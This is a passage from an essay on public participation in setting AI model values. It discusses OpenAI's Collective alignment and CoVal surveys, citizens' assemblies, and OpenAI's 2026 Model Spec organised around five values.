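A more basic weakness is that people approved each principle separately. The resulting principles included that the model should be as friendly as possible and as objective as possible. These conflict when a user shows a chatbot a hopeless business plan, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. The Moral Machine at least forced people to choose between things they valued. Selecting statements by consensus also removes the subjects people disagree about, which are the ones where a company most needs guidance.

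### Judging answers instead of writing rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

OpenAI compared these opinions with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

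The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matched public opinion. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, and that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the model's rankings may have matched the participants' because of that earlier training.

The company used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested amendments. In the other, a model generated amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method can handle far more answers, but it missed subtleties. In one conversation, only the researcher recognised that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

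OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to change the more fundamental rules. They had reason to be careful, because participants had judged each conversation in isolation. Someone might approve of a chatbot writing erotica without considering children's safety, or of a persuasive political message without considering the effect of a campaign sending millions of them. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the company had understood their views.

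In January 2026 OpenAI published further answers from the same people, which go some way to meeting Nyholm's objection that surveys record choices without reasons. Participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. In *CoVal*, each criterion that a response meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the response's score. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 12, while one that a single person rated 9 contributes 9. When 982 people later ranked new responses, they preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking for about three quarters of the pairs, so they predicted the crowd better than they predicted individuals.

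Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version with no more than four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a user's question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the short version leaves out both the criterion to avoid religious commentary and the criterion to explain the Islamic context. The researchers accept that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views in their sample, as usually happens when many opinions are reduced to a few rules.

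A chatbot has less need than a car for a single set of rules. Two cars cannot follow different rules in the same crash, but a chatbot can give a religious user and a secular one different answers. OpenAI doubts that any one set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and lets people customise its models. This works well when the answer affects only the person who asked. It does not help women when a manager wants to avoid hiring them, because the manager chooses the settings.

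### Talking it over

Participants in these exercises explained their choices or voted on other people's statements, but they did not have to answer objections. Huang and colleagues distinguish methods based on social choice from deliberative ones, in which people weigh arguments together. In a citizens' assembly, which is a deliberative method, randomly selected people usually meet for several days to question experts, discuss the evidence and agree on recommendations. Polis combines elements of both, since participants set much of the agenda but their votes determine the result.

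In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) created Alignment Assemblies to find out how the public could influence AI. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes a partnership with OpenAI to pilot them. The public constitution came out of the same programme, but the people who wrote it voted online and never met to debate it. It is good evidence that a company can train a model on the public's rules, but little evidence of whether discussion would have produced better rules.

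Discussion could help with some of the problems of surveys. An assembly could consider what a chatbot should do when friendliness and objectivity conflict, and its members could change their minds for reasons that others can examine. But an assembly that spent an hour on each of the 986 prompts in *CoVal* would need almost 25 working weeks. It would do better to take a few disputed subjects, such as political content, and leave the rest to surveys.

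Members of an assembly may also end up with views that the rest of the public does not share, because they have spent days thinking about the subject. Their recommendations may be better considered than a survey's results but less useful for predicting what people will accept.

Software can make large consultations easier to run, for example by sorting opinions and finding statements that opposing groups both support. However, OpenAI warns that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret. If a model summarises the discussion and drafts the rule, participants need a way to check that the rule matches what they meant.

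### Values that a company writes itself

For now, developers make most decisions about the values of AI models. In its summary of the public constitution experiment, Anthropic acknowledged that a small number of developers set these values, with little opportunity for the public to contribute.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five human values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values because their instructions will not cover every situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits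 set by OpenAI and the developer. The company's current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

A company can write a more coherent document than a thousand people voting on separate statements. Unlike the public constitution, the Spec includes a chain of command that determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict. A company can also account for dangers that can't be seen in any single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation.

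But a chain of command settles conflicts between people's instructions, which is different from settling conflicts between values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that few people would disagree with the five values, but that they often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. Close cases are more informative, as in the kidney studies. A company that wants to explain its values to the public or to a model has to publish its answers to difficult cases too.

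The Spec warns models against privately deciding "what future society should choose". OpenAI still chooses the models' values, though it does not claim that it should do so alone. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In a separate study, OpenAI trained a model on beneficial traits that its researchers had selected, and wrote that deciding which values AI should ultimately have requires deliberation across society.

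So far, the people it has consulted can suggest changes to the Spec but cannot adopt or veto them. This falls far short of Rahwan's standard of legitimacy. Dissatisfied users can at least switch to another company's chatbot, but job applicants cannot choose which chatbot an employer uses to screen them.
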